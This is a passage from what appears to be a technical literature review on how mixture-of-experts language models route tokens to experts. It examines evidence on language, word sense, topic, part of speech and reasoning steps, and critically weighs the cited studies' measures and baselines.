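Some models lack the early half of the U-shape. In OLMoE, most languages do not show it, although French and Chinese do. Bandarkar and colleagues think this may be because OLMoE trained mainly on English and handles other languages poorly.

In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens of text in seven languages. The model improved in the non-English languages, but routing still differed least between languages in the first layer and most in the last ones. Better language skills therefore did not produce the U-shape. However, the additional training was less than 1% of the original amount and may have been too short to reorganise the early layers.

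The two studies also measured divergence differently. Khandelwal and colleagues did not normalise it by entropy. If routing probabilities are close to uniform in early layers, the raw divergence between two languages can be low even when they favour different experts. Some of the apparent conflict could therefore disappear if both studies used the same measure.

Phi-3.5-MoE is an exception for another reason. Its first layer uses the same few experts for every language, and Bandarkar and colleagues suspect poor load balancing. The imbalance was extreme in small models that Mohamud and colleagues trained without a balancing loss. Expert use in the first two layers was close to what it would be if every token went to the same two of eight experts. If nearly all tokens get the same experts, routing cannot reveal much about a token, even when the residual stream identifies it perfectly. Early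 routing therefore depends on the token only where the early routers send different tokens to different experts.

Models also differ in how the concentration of their routing changes with depth. In Bandarkar and colleagues' four models, the entropy of each token's routing probabilities broadly declined with depth, so routers became more selective. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the opposite in a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The average probability of the top expert fell from 0.29 in the first layer to 0.09 in the last. The last layer was still quite selective, since its entropy of 4.92 nats corresponds to about 137 equally likely experts, although the paper describes this entropy as approaching the maximum of 6.93.

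Routing does not follow a simple progression in older encoder-decoder models either. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) found that routing was markedly less sensitive to context in the decoder than in the encoder, although the decoder comes later. But a decoder starts again from the embeddings of its own tokens, so its first layers do not simply continue the encoder's processing.

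### What the last layers respond to

The last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so their residual stream may represent the coming output as much as the current input. The French answers fit this explanation, since blocking late experts changed the model's output language but left its calculations mostly correct. Routing within non-English sentences also becomes especially uniform in the last layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues found that two tokens from the same non-English sentence shared many more experts than two tokens from an English one. They suggest that the models have many late experts for producing English but only a few for other languages.

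In Khandelwal and colleagues' multilingual OLMoE, languages that shared more vocabulary had more similar routing in the final layer, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence. Hindi and Marathi, which share over 90% of their tokens, had similar routing. English and Dutch did not, because although they are related, they share only about 9% of their tokens. Shared vocabulary predicted routing better than language family, syntax or geography did. This could reflect either the input tokens or the tokens the model is about to produce, because both come from the same vocabulary.

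Wang and colleagues report that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts when processing a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Expert use diverged once the model began answering the question. In another test, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how often the model used them on a single paragraph. Prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when they included the model's answers.

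One proposed explanation is that late hidden states converge because gpt-oss-20b starts its answers with the same formatting tokens whatever the question. The effect was weaker without the chat template, and nothing comparable was found in an instruction-tuned model not trained for reasoning. But only the last position in the prompt directly predicts the first token of the answer, so this does not explain why earlier positions should also converge on the same experts.

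If late routing follows the expected output, that could also help explain why same-token overlap in Hayashi and colleagues' data rose between layers 26 and 38 in matched programs, from 0.575 to 0.616, but fell in unmatched ones, from 0.433 to 0.401. Matched programs contain the same code, so a token that appears in both is more likely to be followed by the same token in each. Comparing pairs with the same current token but different next tokens would test this explanation.

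## Whether the same word in another context goes to other experts

Hayashi and colleagues' comparison of forked programs and Wang and colleagues' "apple" texts both show that a token's experts change with the text around it. They don't show whether the change depends on the word's meaning, because a new context also changes the neighbouring words, the topic and often the kind of text. Test sets from linguistics control these differences better. Some pair two sentences that use one word in either the same sense or different senses, and others change only one word in a sentence. Paraphrases are less useful here because they change both the word and its context.

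### Human ratings of word pairs

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas used such test sets in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* to study Switch Transformer models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. For each word, they averaged the router's softmax probabilities over the word's tokens, then compared two words' distributions with a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the word pairs with the most similar routing were also the ones that people had rated as most similar. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated.

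For words without context, the correlation in the encoder averaged 0.31 with ratings of association (as between "coffee" and "cup") and 0.19 with ratings of strict similarity (as between "cup" and "mug"). The decoder's averages were 0.14 and 0.12. Arnold and colleagues conclude that routing depends more on common concepts than on strict meaning. However, the two sets of ratings cover different words, which may explain some of the gap.

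Another test set includes a passage for each word, and its ratings describe the words as they are used in those passages. The table shows how well routing correlated with these ratings when the model received only the words and when it also received the passages.

| Experts per layer | Encoder, word alone | Encoder, in passage | Decoder, word alone | Decoder, in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.318 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
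| 16 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| 32 | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.256 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.376 |
| 128 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.256 |

In the encoder, the passages raised the correlation at every size, and most in the two largest models. The average rose from 0.28 to 0.38, so routing accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranked ratings instead of 8%. The decoder's average barely changed because a large drop in the 32-expert model offset gains in the 64- and 128-expert models.

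These correlations are weak evidence about repeated words, because only 8% of the pairs in this set contain the same word twice. A word on its own is also an unusual input for a model trained on running text, so part of the improvement may come simply from making the input more like the training text.

Arnold and colleagues used Words-in-Context (WiC), a set of sentence pairs that share a target word. They measured the gap in routing similarity, in standard deviations, between pairs where the word has the same sense and pairs where its sense differs. In the encoder, the gap grew through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then shrank slightly. In the decoder, it was considerably smaller throughout. Words with more dictionary meanings did not have a significantly larger gap.

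The distributions behind this gap overlap, and each has a peak at low similarity and another at high similarity, even though Arnold and colleagues associate the high peak with shared contexts and the low peak with different ones. Their plot also pools models with 8 to 128 experts. Typical similarity scores may differ between these models, which alone could produce two peaks.

### One word in two senses

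A decoder routes a word before it reads what follows. In "the bank was muddy", nothing before "bank" shows which kind of bank it is. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, avoided this problem by giving the model a sentence, asking it to define the target word in that context, and starting the answer for it with a phrase that ends in the target word. By that last occurrence, the model has read the whole sentence, and the words just before the target are the same in every prompt. Asking for a definition may make any effect larger than it would be in ordinary reading.

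They tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models on about 1,000 WiC pairs. If two selections of $k$ experts from $N$ share $o$ experts, their overlap score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

which is 0 at the chance level for evenly used experts and 1 for identical selections. Popular experts raise the true chance level, but this hardly affects the comparison between same-sense and different-sense pairs, because the formula subtracts the same constant from both.

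In all six models, same-sense pairs shared more experts, and the difference averaged over layers was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). But the differences were small, between 0 and roughly 0.06 in Olson and colleagues' plots. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts, a difference of 0.06 is slightly less than half an expert per layer. In Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, it is less than a tenth of an expert. The difference was largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

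Olson and colleagues report that the effect grows with model size, apart from an unusually strong effect in the smaller Llama 4 model. Six models from three families can't establish this, because the models also differ in training and number of experts.

Same-sense pairs may also share a topic, so the extra overlap could come from topic instead of word sense. For example, two sentences about river banks are probably closer in topic than a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Separating the two effects would require sentences on one topic that use the word in different senses. The target word's form can vary too. Olson and colleagues' illustration pairs "carry" with "carries", which are different vocabulary entries in many models.

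### Replacing the word and keeping the sentence

In their second experiment, Olson and colleagues used SWORDS, a collection of sentences with suggested substitutes for one word. For example, they replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with "splendid", which is close in meaning, and with "notable", which is more distant. In all six models, the original word shared significantly more experts with the close substitute than with the distant one ($p < 0.0001$).

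This is weaker evidence than the WiC result that context affects routing, because the context never changes. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a router that responded only to the embedding could still send "glorious" and "splendid" to similar experts.

The two experiments can be compared because they use the same models, prompt and score. In the Mixtral plots, the score for a repeated word stays at roughly 0.7 or above in every layer, whether or not the sense changes. When the word changes and the sentence stays the same, the score falls to roughly 0.25 in some layers. Replacing the word can therefore change the routing much more than replacing the sentence around it. Olson and colleagues write that their findings challenge the assumption that routing is primarily token-based. The results rule out routing by token alone, but at least in Mixtral, the token may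 still have the larger influence.

### Words for doubt in DeepSeek-R1

Olson and colleagues also looked for routing by meaning in the text DeepSeek-R1 writes while reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on about 200,000 router inputs from layer 7, which they collected while the model worked through 100 steps of a simulated science task. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature is easiest to interpret from the tokens that activate it.

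The feature that responded most to "Wait" also responded to "bet", "probably" and "attempt". Olson and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign of uncertainty or double-checking. They list the five most frequent experts for each of ten tokens that activate it. Experts 133 and 136 each appear in eight of the ten lists.

However, Olson and colleagues give no baseline for how often each expert is chosen overall, and their other lists suggest that one is needed. Expert 136 also appears for all ten tokens they list for a feature found through "UUID", a kind of identifier code unrelated to doubt. The "Wait" feature also responds to "3" and "output". The choice of experts also clearly varies with the token itself, since "Wait" and "wait" share only one of their five most frequent experts. Olson and colleagues claim that the experts control high-level reasoning, but they did not intervene on any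 expert, so their tables can show only an association.

### The "bank" example

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak gave a model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" and found that 86% of the chosen experts differed. The model has only about 80 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts and selects four of them in each of three successive hops. Its router projects the hidden state into 64 dimensions and picks the experts whose learned directions have the highest cosine similarity to the result.

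The Jaccard similarities over the three hops were 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%. Each selection has four experts, so these correspond to one, one and two shared experts. The 86% figure is one minus the first Jaccard similarity. As a share of the four selected experts, the change is 75%. One shared expert is far more than chance would produce, since two random selections of four from 1,024 share 0.016 experts on average. So the token still strongly influences the selection in this example, even though most of the experts change.

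Ternovtsii and Bilak call the routing "genuinely semantic, not positional", but one pair of phrases cannot establish that. The preceding word changes along with the meaning of "bank", so the router might be responding to "river" or "central" directly. A useful control would compare "muddy river bank" with "sandy lake bank", where the sense stays the same. If that change also replaced three of the four experts, the example would show only that the router is sensitive to context, whether or not the meaning changes.

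### The same output after different reasoning

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, also held a token fixed, but chose the token the model produces rather than the one it reads. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and compared the routing at points where all the solutions contain the same token. They recorded the routing at the step that predicts this token. If a solution ends with "The answer is 12.", the experts recorded for the end-of-text token are those that processed the full stop. Another solution may end with a different character, so the input token can vary even when the output token is the same.

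Chen and colleagues compared pairs of solutions using weighted Jaccard similarity. For every expert in every layer, they took the smaller and the larger of the two solutions' routing weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. They tested whether a solution's nearest neighbours by this measure came from the same group as the solution.

| Fixed output | Groups | Neighbours from another group | Expected by chance |
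|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token, Qwen | 10 mathematics problems | under 5% | about 90% |
| Marker before the final answer, gpt-oss | Low, medium and high reasoning budget | under 1% | about 67% |

The chance levels assume groups of equal size. Chen and colleagues conclude that even with the output token fixed, the experts retain information about the task family, the problem and the reasoning budget, but the two tests cover only the problem and the budget.

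The Qwen result is consistent with routing that depends only on the input token. Solutions to the same problem often end with the same answer and so with the same last few tokens. A router that worked as a lookup table could then separate the problems without using any context. The gpt-oss test avoids this problem at the second and third tokens of its marker, where the input token is the same in every solution. Any difference in routing there must come from earlier text. However, that text includes an explicit instruction about how much to reason, and the solutions probably differ in length as well. The routers may be responding to either of these instead of to a distinct mode of reasoning.

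Low error rates also do not show how many experts differ. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the routers select eight experts for each token in each of 48 layers, which makes 384 selections per token. A difference in a small but consistent fraction of them would be enough to make solutions to the same problem each other's nearest neighbours.

Another experiment suggests that the routing contains information about the answer before the model writes it. For each question, Chen and colleagues compared the solutions' routing only at the marker that opens the answer, and picked the solution whose routing was most similar to that of its neighbours. The chosen solution was correct 71.1% of the time on mathematics and science questions, compared with 66.3% for a random solution and 73.6% for a majority vote over the written answers. Accuracy rose to 73.9% with a 16-token window, but that window includes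 the first tokens of the answer. The method relies on agreement among solutions, so it fails when most of them make the same mistake.

### Routers with extra context

Some designers think ordinary routers receive too little context, so they supply more. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, propose a router called MCF-MOE. It first takes a weighted average of the most similar tokens among those shortly before the current one and adds it to the current token's hidden state. It then uses the result as a query to attend over the hidden states of the previous three layers, and calculates the logits from the attention output.

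| Test (lower is better) | Standard router | HyperRouter | MCF-MOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia characters, bits per character | 1.307 | 1.141 | 1.126 |
| Wikipedia words, perplexity | 46.96 | 26.41 | 25.98 |
| News text in a 16-billion-parameter model, bits per character | 5.294 | 4.280 | 1.099 |

The baselines behind the large gains over the standard router are doubtful. Guessing each character from its overall frequency in English would score better than 5.294 bits per character, so the standard model in the last row evidently failed to train properly. The perplexity of 46.96 is also suspicious. In a separate comparison on the same text that stopped after 20,000 training steps, the standard router reached 29.09 and MCF-MOE reached 27.84, an advantage of 1.25 points rather than 21.

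HyperRouter generates its routing weights with a small auxiliary network and receives no extra context, yet it comes close to MCF-MOE on both Wikipedia tests. Most of the improvement over the standard router on these tests is therefore possible without more context. When Huang and colleagues removed only the information from neighbouring tokens, perplexity rose from 27.84 to 28.53, and when they removed only the information from earlier layers, it rose to 28.12. Both kinds of information seem to help a little, but using each also adds computation. A fair control would keep the added computation but use only the token's own current hidden state as input.

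Huang and colleagues also used a separate language model to group token occurrences by meaning, then measured how much could be inferred about a token's group from its top expert. After correction for chance, MCF-MOE scored 0.143. A router with random, frozen weights came second with 0.077, which suggests that much of this grouping already exists in the hidden states. The groups may partly reflect token identity, because occurrences of the same word often have similar representations.

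Other designs use the same idea. *THOR-MoE* (2025), a translation model, mixes each token's vector with an average of the preceding output tokens, using a learned gate to set the proportions. *MetaMoE* (2026) blends in an average over the whole sequence because similar tokens can belong to different domains. It has a particular reason to do so, since it combines experts that different parties trained on private data that its router never receives. In *HERO-MoE* (2026), the router has a second block of weights for information from earlier layers, and scaling keeps the initial spread of the logits from growing with depth.

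Attention has already added context to the input of ordinary routers, and the WiC experiments show that the routers' choices respond to it. The gains therefore don't show that these routers lack context, but they are consistent with a router leaving some useful context unused when it applies one linear map to a single vector. For example, a router cannot recover the separate outputs of earlier layers from their sum in the residual stream.

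### A reliable effect and a dominant one

With enough sentence pairs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose overlap scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each group has 500 pairs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then $0.1\sqrt{2/500} \approx 0.006$. A difference of 0.025 would be about four standard errors, enough to be significant at $p < 0.001$. In DeepSeek-R1, which chooses eight experts per token, that difference would amount to a fifth of one expert.

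Context is dominant only if changing it alters the routing more than changing the word does. The Mixtral plots suggest that the word matters more, as does the higher overlap of same-token pairs in Hayashi and colleagues' aligned programs.

A cleaner test would place many words in many contexts and split each expert's logit for word $w$ in context $c$ into four parts:

$$s_i(w,c) = m_i + a_i(w) + b_i(c) + d_i(w,c)$$

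Here $m_i$ is the expert's average logit, $a_i$ depends only on the word, $b_i$ depends only on the context, and $d_i$ is specific to the combination of the two. The variances of the last three parts would measure how much each contributes and help separate topic from word sense. A financial text might raise the same experts' logits for all its words, which would appear in $b_i$. If "river" changes the routing of "bank" differently from that of "water", the difference would appear in $d_i$. None of the experiments above makes this separation, so their context effects could come largely from topic.

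Even a large change in routing may have little effect on what the model writes. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) compares runs of one model with and without a demonstration in the prompt. It splits the change in the experts' combined output into a part due to different routing weights and a part due to different hidden states. The routing part has a smaller relative effect once it is added to the residual stream. For example, if new routing weights change the experts' output by 30% of its length, and that output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, the stream changes by only 3%.

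## What topic, grammar and task information can be recovered from routing

The sense of a word changes only a small part of its routing. Broader properties, such as the topic of a text, the part of speech of a word or the kind of reasoning step a model is writing, may be easier to recover because they can affect routing slightly across many tokens and layers. But recovering a property with a probe does not show that it affects the choice of experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 120 of a token's 128 router logits in each layer belong to experts that the router does not select, and a probe can use differences among those 120 that have no effect on which experts are selected.

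### Topic in Mixtral and OLMoE

Mixtral's developers concluded in *Mixtral of Experts* that its routing follows syntax more closely than topic. They ran parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, through the model and counted how often each expert was among the two selected in the first, middle and last layers. The distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although the developers had expected that some experts might specialise in such subjects. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems produced a slightly different distribution.

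Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer topic patterns in OLMoE. They measured the share of each domain's tokens that each expert processed. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every arXiv token, against a chance level of 12.5%, and many others were well above or below chance for arXiv or for code. The router spread general web text more evenly across experts. When they applied the same measure to Mixtral, every expert stayed close to the chance level of 25% in all domains, so the difference between the two models doesn't come from how the two teams measured it.

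The measure still affects how specialised an expert looks, because a popular expert scores highly for every domain. Dividing by the expert's overall share of tokens corrects for this. With $E$ for an expert and $D$ for a domain,

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the expert is not specialized in the domain. Lasy and colleagues used the right-hand form when they repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, and found that some experts were strongly specialized in code or scientific papers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) makes a similar correction, scoring an expert zero if it processes the same mix of tokens as its layer does on average.

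If tokens are spread evenly across experts, $P(E)$ is $k/N$, so this ratio cannot exceed $N/k$, which is 4 in Mixtral, 8 in OLMoE and 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each Mixtral expert would then process a quarter of all tokens, so it could not process biology alone unless biology made up at least a quarter of the text. OLMoE also has 1,024 routed experts across its layers, compared with Mixtral's 256, which gives it more chances to produce a striking example.

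Mixtral's routing could contain information about topic even though its distributions look even. Suppose an expert processes 25% of tokens in biology texts and 27% in philosophy texts, a difference too small to notice on a plot. Over a text of 2,000 tokens, the standard error of the share is about one percentage point if tokens are independent, so this expert alone separates the topics by two standard errors. A probe that combined all 256 experts might identify the topic quite reliably. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, though, so real texts would provide less evidence than this calculation suggests.

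### Why some models show clearer topic patterns

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts are more alike because they all began as copies of one dense network. Xue and colleagues explained Mixtral's weak token patterns the same way. A common starting point can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral's routing does distinguish parts of speech, as described below. It would have to prevent experts from specialising by topic while still letting them specialise by grammar.

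*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. It scored each neuron (one hidden unit inside an expert) by how much it contributed to the layer's output, and called an expert "enriched" for a domain if it held a disproportionate number of neurons that were important only for that domain. On new text, enriched experts' share of routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher in their own domain than in other domains, depending on the model.

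The number of experts does not explain this range. The gap was 4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 14 in OLMoE and 20 in GLM-4.7-Flash, although all three have 60 to 64 routed experts per layer. Differences in training or in the number of experts selected per token must also matter.

Part of the link between neurons and routing comes from how the score is calculated, because a neuron's contribution depends on the routing weight of its expert. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference was 0.37–0.67, but it fell to 0.16–0.38 after Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used. The routing preference itself doesn't depend on this link, since it also appeared in text that they didn't use to choose the experts.

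Zhou and colleagues argue that their result reconciles the earlier studies, because experts can serve several domains and still favour some of them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that experts can serve several domains. In three models, a small group of experts took most of the routing weight in every domain of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Experts outside this "standing committee" handled more of the domain-specific knowledge. A measure based on total routing weight would mostly reflect the committee and could miss the topic signal in the other experts.

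However, MMLU questions are all multiple-choice, so the shared format may explain some of what the committee does. Zhou and colleagues found that the experts' most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free generation overlapped by only 35% when the content or language was the same, compared with 61–67% between samples in the same format. Apparent differences between topics can also be differences in format, such as the LaTeX markup in arXiv papers.

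Topics also differ in vocabulary. In OLMoE's layer 7, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same experts were often active on GitHub and arXiv text. One of them was the top expert for a large share of the occurrences of "sq", "YR" and "GHz", which are common in measurements. Another processed words such as "Jesus", "God" and "Quran", and a third processed names of countries. A router that responded only to the current token could produce the same lists, so they don't establish that these experts specialise in science, religion and geography. The percentages are also noisy for rare tokens, some of which occurred as few as ten times.

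Vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the difference between domains. Zhou and colleagues report that it largely persisted when they considered only tokens that occur in every domain. That result concerns neurons, though, and comparing expert selections in the same way would test more directly whether topic affects routing beyond the choice of words.

### Routing when domains are easy to separate

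In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a setting where the best routing is easier to define. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages (German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic). The models had one MoE layer with 32 experts and selected four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

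They measured specialisation with routing purity. For each expert, this is the largest share of its tokens that comes from any one language, averaged over the experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d P(d \mid E_i)$$

An expert that served a single language would score 1, and one that served all eight equally would score 1/8. The measure excludes tokens not typical of any language, such as digits and punctuation.

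Falke and colleagues then compared learned routers with a reference router that restricted language-specific tokens to their language's four experts. Restricting about half of all tokens gave a lower prediction loss than any learned router they tried, but restricting every token gave the highest loss of all. Dividing experts by domain can therefore improve a model, but only for tokens that clearly belong to a domain.

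The 98 training configurations also support Lasy and colleagues' theoretical argument that balancing can work against topic specialisation. When the balancing loss applied to one sequence at a time, the model could gain purity only by using its experts less evenly. Balancing over more sequences allowed both high purity and even use, and all four balancing methods worked well when applied over enough sequences. Limits on expert capacity also reduced purity, and the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation.

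In models with 9.6 billion parameters trained on an ordinary mix of text, balancing expert use over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss, most of all on specialised text such as arXiv papers and mathematics. The experts were used equally evenly in all these runs. This suggests that balancing over more text improved specialisation, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the loss rather than the routing.

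Routers in the small models could achieve high purity by working as a lookup table on individual tokens, without using topic or even context. Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the language from the token alone, and it was correct 79% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%. The testbed shows that routers can separate domains clearly when tokens reveal the domain. Biology and philosophy papers in English are much harder to separate because they share most of their common words.

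*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found weak topic specialisation when a router chose experts once per sequence, but none when it chose them for each token. Frozen and learned sequence-level routers gave similar results, so the weak pattern did not depend on training the router. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training produced diffuse routing with or without a balancing loss, while adding a loss that rewarded task-based routing sent each task mostly to one expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so task specialisation brought little benefit.

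### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested whether a token's part of speech can be recovered from routing. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six models and recorded the experts selected for each token in every layer. They then used a small neural network to predict from this record which of 15 part-of-speech categories each token belonged to.

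| Model | Routed experts per layer | Accuracy from all selected experts | Accuracy from top-1 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DBRX | 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Assigning every word its most common part of speech gives an accuracy of 0.91, higher than predicting from routing achieves for any of the six models. Antoine and colleagues point out that predicting from routing is harder because the network never receives the word itself, but the network may be able to infer it. In gpt-oss-20b, Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder identified 63% of tokens exactly from their own routing, and many of its errors could still be words of the same class. A network that first recovered the approximate word and then its usual part of speech could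 score well even if the routers did not respond to grammar.

Antoine and colleagues made this shortcut easier by assigning tokens at random to the training and test sets. The same word can appear in both sets, and even the pieces of one occurrence can be split between them. Holding out whole words would test whether routing groups unfamiliar nouns with familiar ones. A stricter test would check whether routing predicts when a word such as "record" is a noun and when it is a verb.

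The differences between models may partly come from the classifier. Its input for Mixtral has 64 entries, one for each of the two experts selected in each of 32 layers, so it receives expert numbers as quantities. This treats expert 20 as closer to expert 21 than to expert 50, although the numbering is arbitrary. The problem should be worse in models with more experts, and the three models with 60 or more do have the lowest scores. Using a separate yes-or-no input for every expert would avoid this problem and might raise OLMoE's score considerably.

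Antoine and colleagues also measured how concentrated the routing was for each part of speech. In Mixtral, the two busiest experts for a part of speech handled 50% of its routing on average, compared with 25% if all experts were used evenly. In OLMoE, the eight busiest handled 49%, compared with 12.5%. Selecting the busiest experts after counting inflates these figures somewhat, particularly if some experts are heavily used for all tokens. Punctuation was especially concentrated, reaching 85% in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE. This could reflect token identity as well as grammar, because there are few different punctuation marks.

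Early layers mattered more than late ones for predicting part of speech from routing in DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE. This is also consistent with the predictor recovering the word and inferring its part of speech from that, since token identity tends to predict routing best in early layers. The study therefore shows that routing contains a good deal of grammatical information, but not that any of it goes beyond what the word's identity provides.

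### Routing weights as sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, built such vectors from routing without further training. They took the softmax probabilities of all experts for the last token of a text and joined the layers end to end:

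$$e_{\text{RW}} = [\,g^{(1)};\, g^{(2)};\, \ldots;\, g^{(L)}\,]$$

Here $g^{(l)}$ holds the probabilities in layer $l$. For OLMoE, the full vector has 16 × 64 = 1,024 entries. It includes the probabilities of unselected experts, so it contains more information than a record of which experts processed the token.

Li and Zhou compared these vectors with the usual alternative, the last token's hidden state in the final layer. They also combined the two by adding their cosine similarities, with a factor $\alpha$ to set the weight of routing:

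$$\text{sim} = \text{sim}_{\text{HS}} + \alpha\,\text{sim}_{\text{RW}}$$

They tested three models on 20 datasets for tasks such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging how similar two sentences are. The table gives average scores over six types of task, where higher is better. "With template" means they put each text into the sentence *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:* before running the model.

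| Model | Template | Hidden state | Routing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | No | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | No | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | Yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

The results with the template show more about what routers respond to, because every text then ends with the same few tokens. A router that responded only to the current token would give every text the same vector. The vectors differed, however, and their similarity had a rank correlation of 0.52–0.60, depending on the model, with human ratings of how similar the texts were. The differences must come from information that attention brought in from the text.

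That information may not reflect deep meaning, because similar sentences usually share words. GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 0.61 on the same kind of test, slightly better than routing in all three models. The hidden states scored 0.60–0.73. Routing was also worse than hidden states at recovering topic. When Li and Zhou used the template to group posts from 20 online discussion groups, routing scored 17–22 out of 100 for agreement with the real groups, while hidden states scored 27–39.

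With the template, routing had a higher overall average than hidden states only in DeepSeekMoE, and this lead is doubtful. It comes from one type of task, deciding whether two short texts match, and hidden states would be ahead without it. The model's hidden-state scores on two datasets for ranking related texts are also odd. They are identical to two decimal places with and without the template, whereas the template raised the other two models' scores by 9 to 14 points.

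Combining routing with hidden states helped in every row of the table. Li and Zhou conclude that routing captures information missing from the hidden state. This is true of the final layer's hidden state, but not of the hidden state in each router's own layer, because the router computes its output from it. The routing vector covers all layers, so it can preserve information from earlier layers that has faded by the last one. Li and Zhou tried to control for this by averaging the hidden states from every layer, which lowered the score. But averaging mixes the layers, while their routing vector keeps them separate. Concatenating compressed hidden states from all layers would be a fairer comparison.

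Li and Zhou also found that routing was less sensitive to the prompt than hidden states were. They used nine templates, which asked the model for a one-word description of features such as a sentence's meaning, style, sentiment or complexity. Similarities based on routing had an average rank correlation of 0.63 between templates, compared with 0.52 for those based on hidden states. The accuracy of the routing-based similarities also varied less across templates.

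This stability is useful for an embedding, but it doesn't show that routing captures meaning better. The final hidden state prepares the model's answer, so it should change when the question is about tone instead of grammar. Routing also covers earlier layers, where the question may have had less effect. Similarities computed from routing and from hidden states had an average correlation of 0.51, which Li and Zhou take as evidence that the two capture largely unrelated information. But similarities computed from hidden states under two different templates had almost the same correlation, 0.52.

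### Kinds of reasoning step

Reasoning models write out their work before answering, often moving between planning, calculating and checking. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) tested whether routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B differs between these steps. They collected 330 solutions to mathematics problems and split them into about 79,000 segments. GPT-5.5 labelled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, recalling a fact, reflection or conclusion.

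They then trained linear probes to predict a segment's label from a single token's 128 router logits in each of the 48 layers. Before training, they subtracted each token's average logit to remove the shift common to all its logits, which cannot affect top-k selection. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the residual stream.

| Input to the probe | Entries | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
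| Router logits, best single layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Residual stream, best single layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |
| Always predicting the most frequent label | – | 0.096 |

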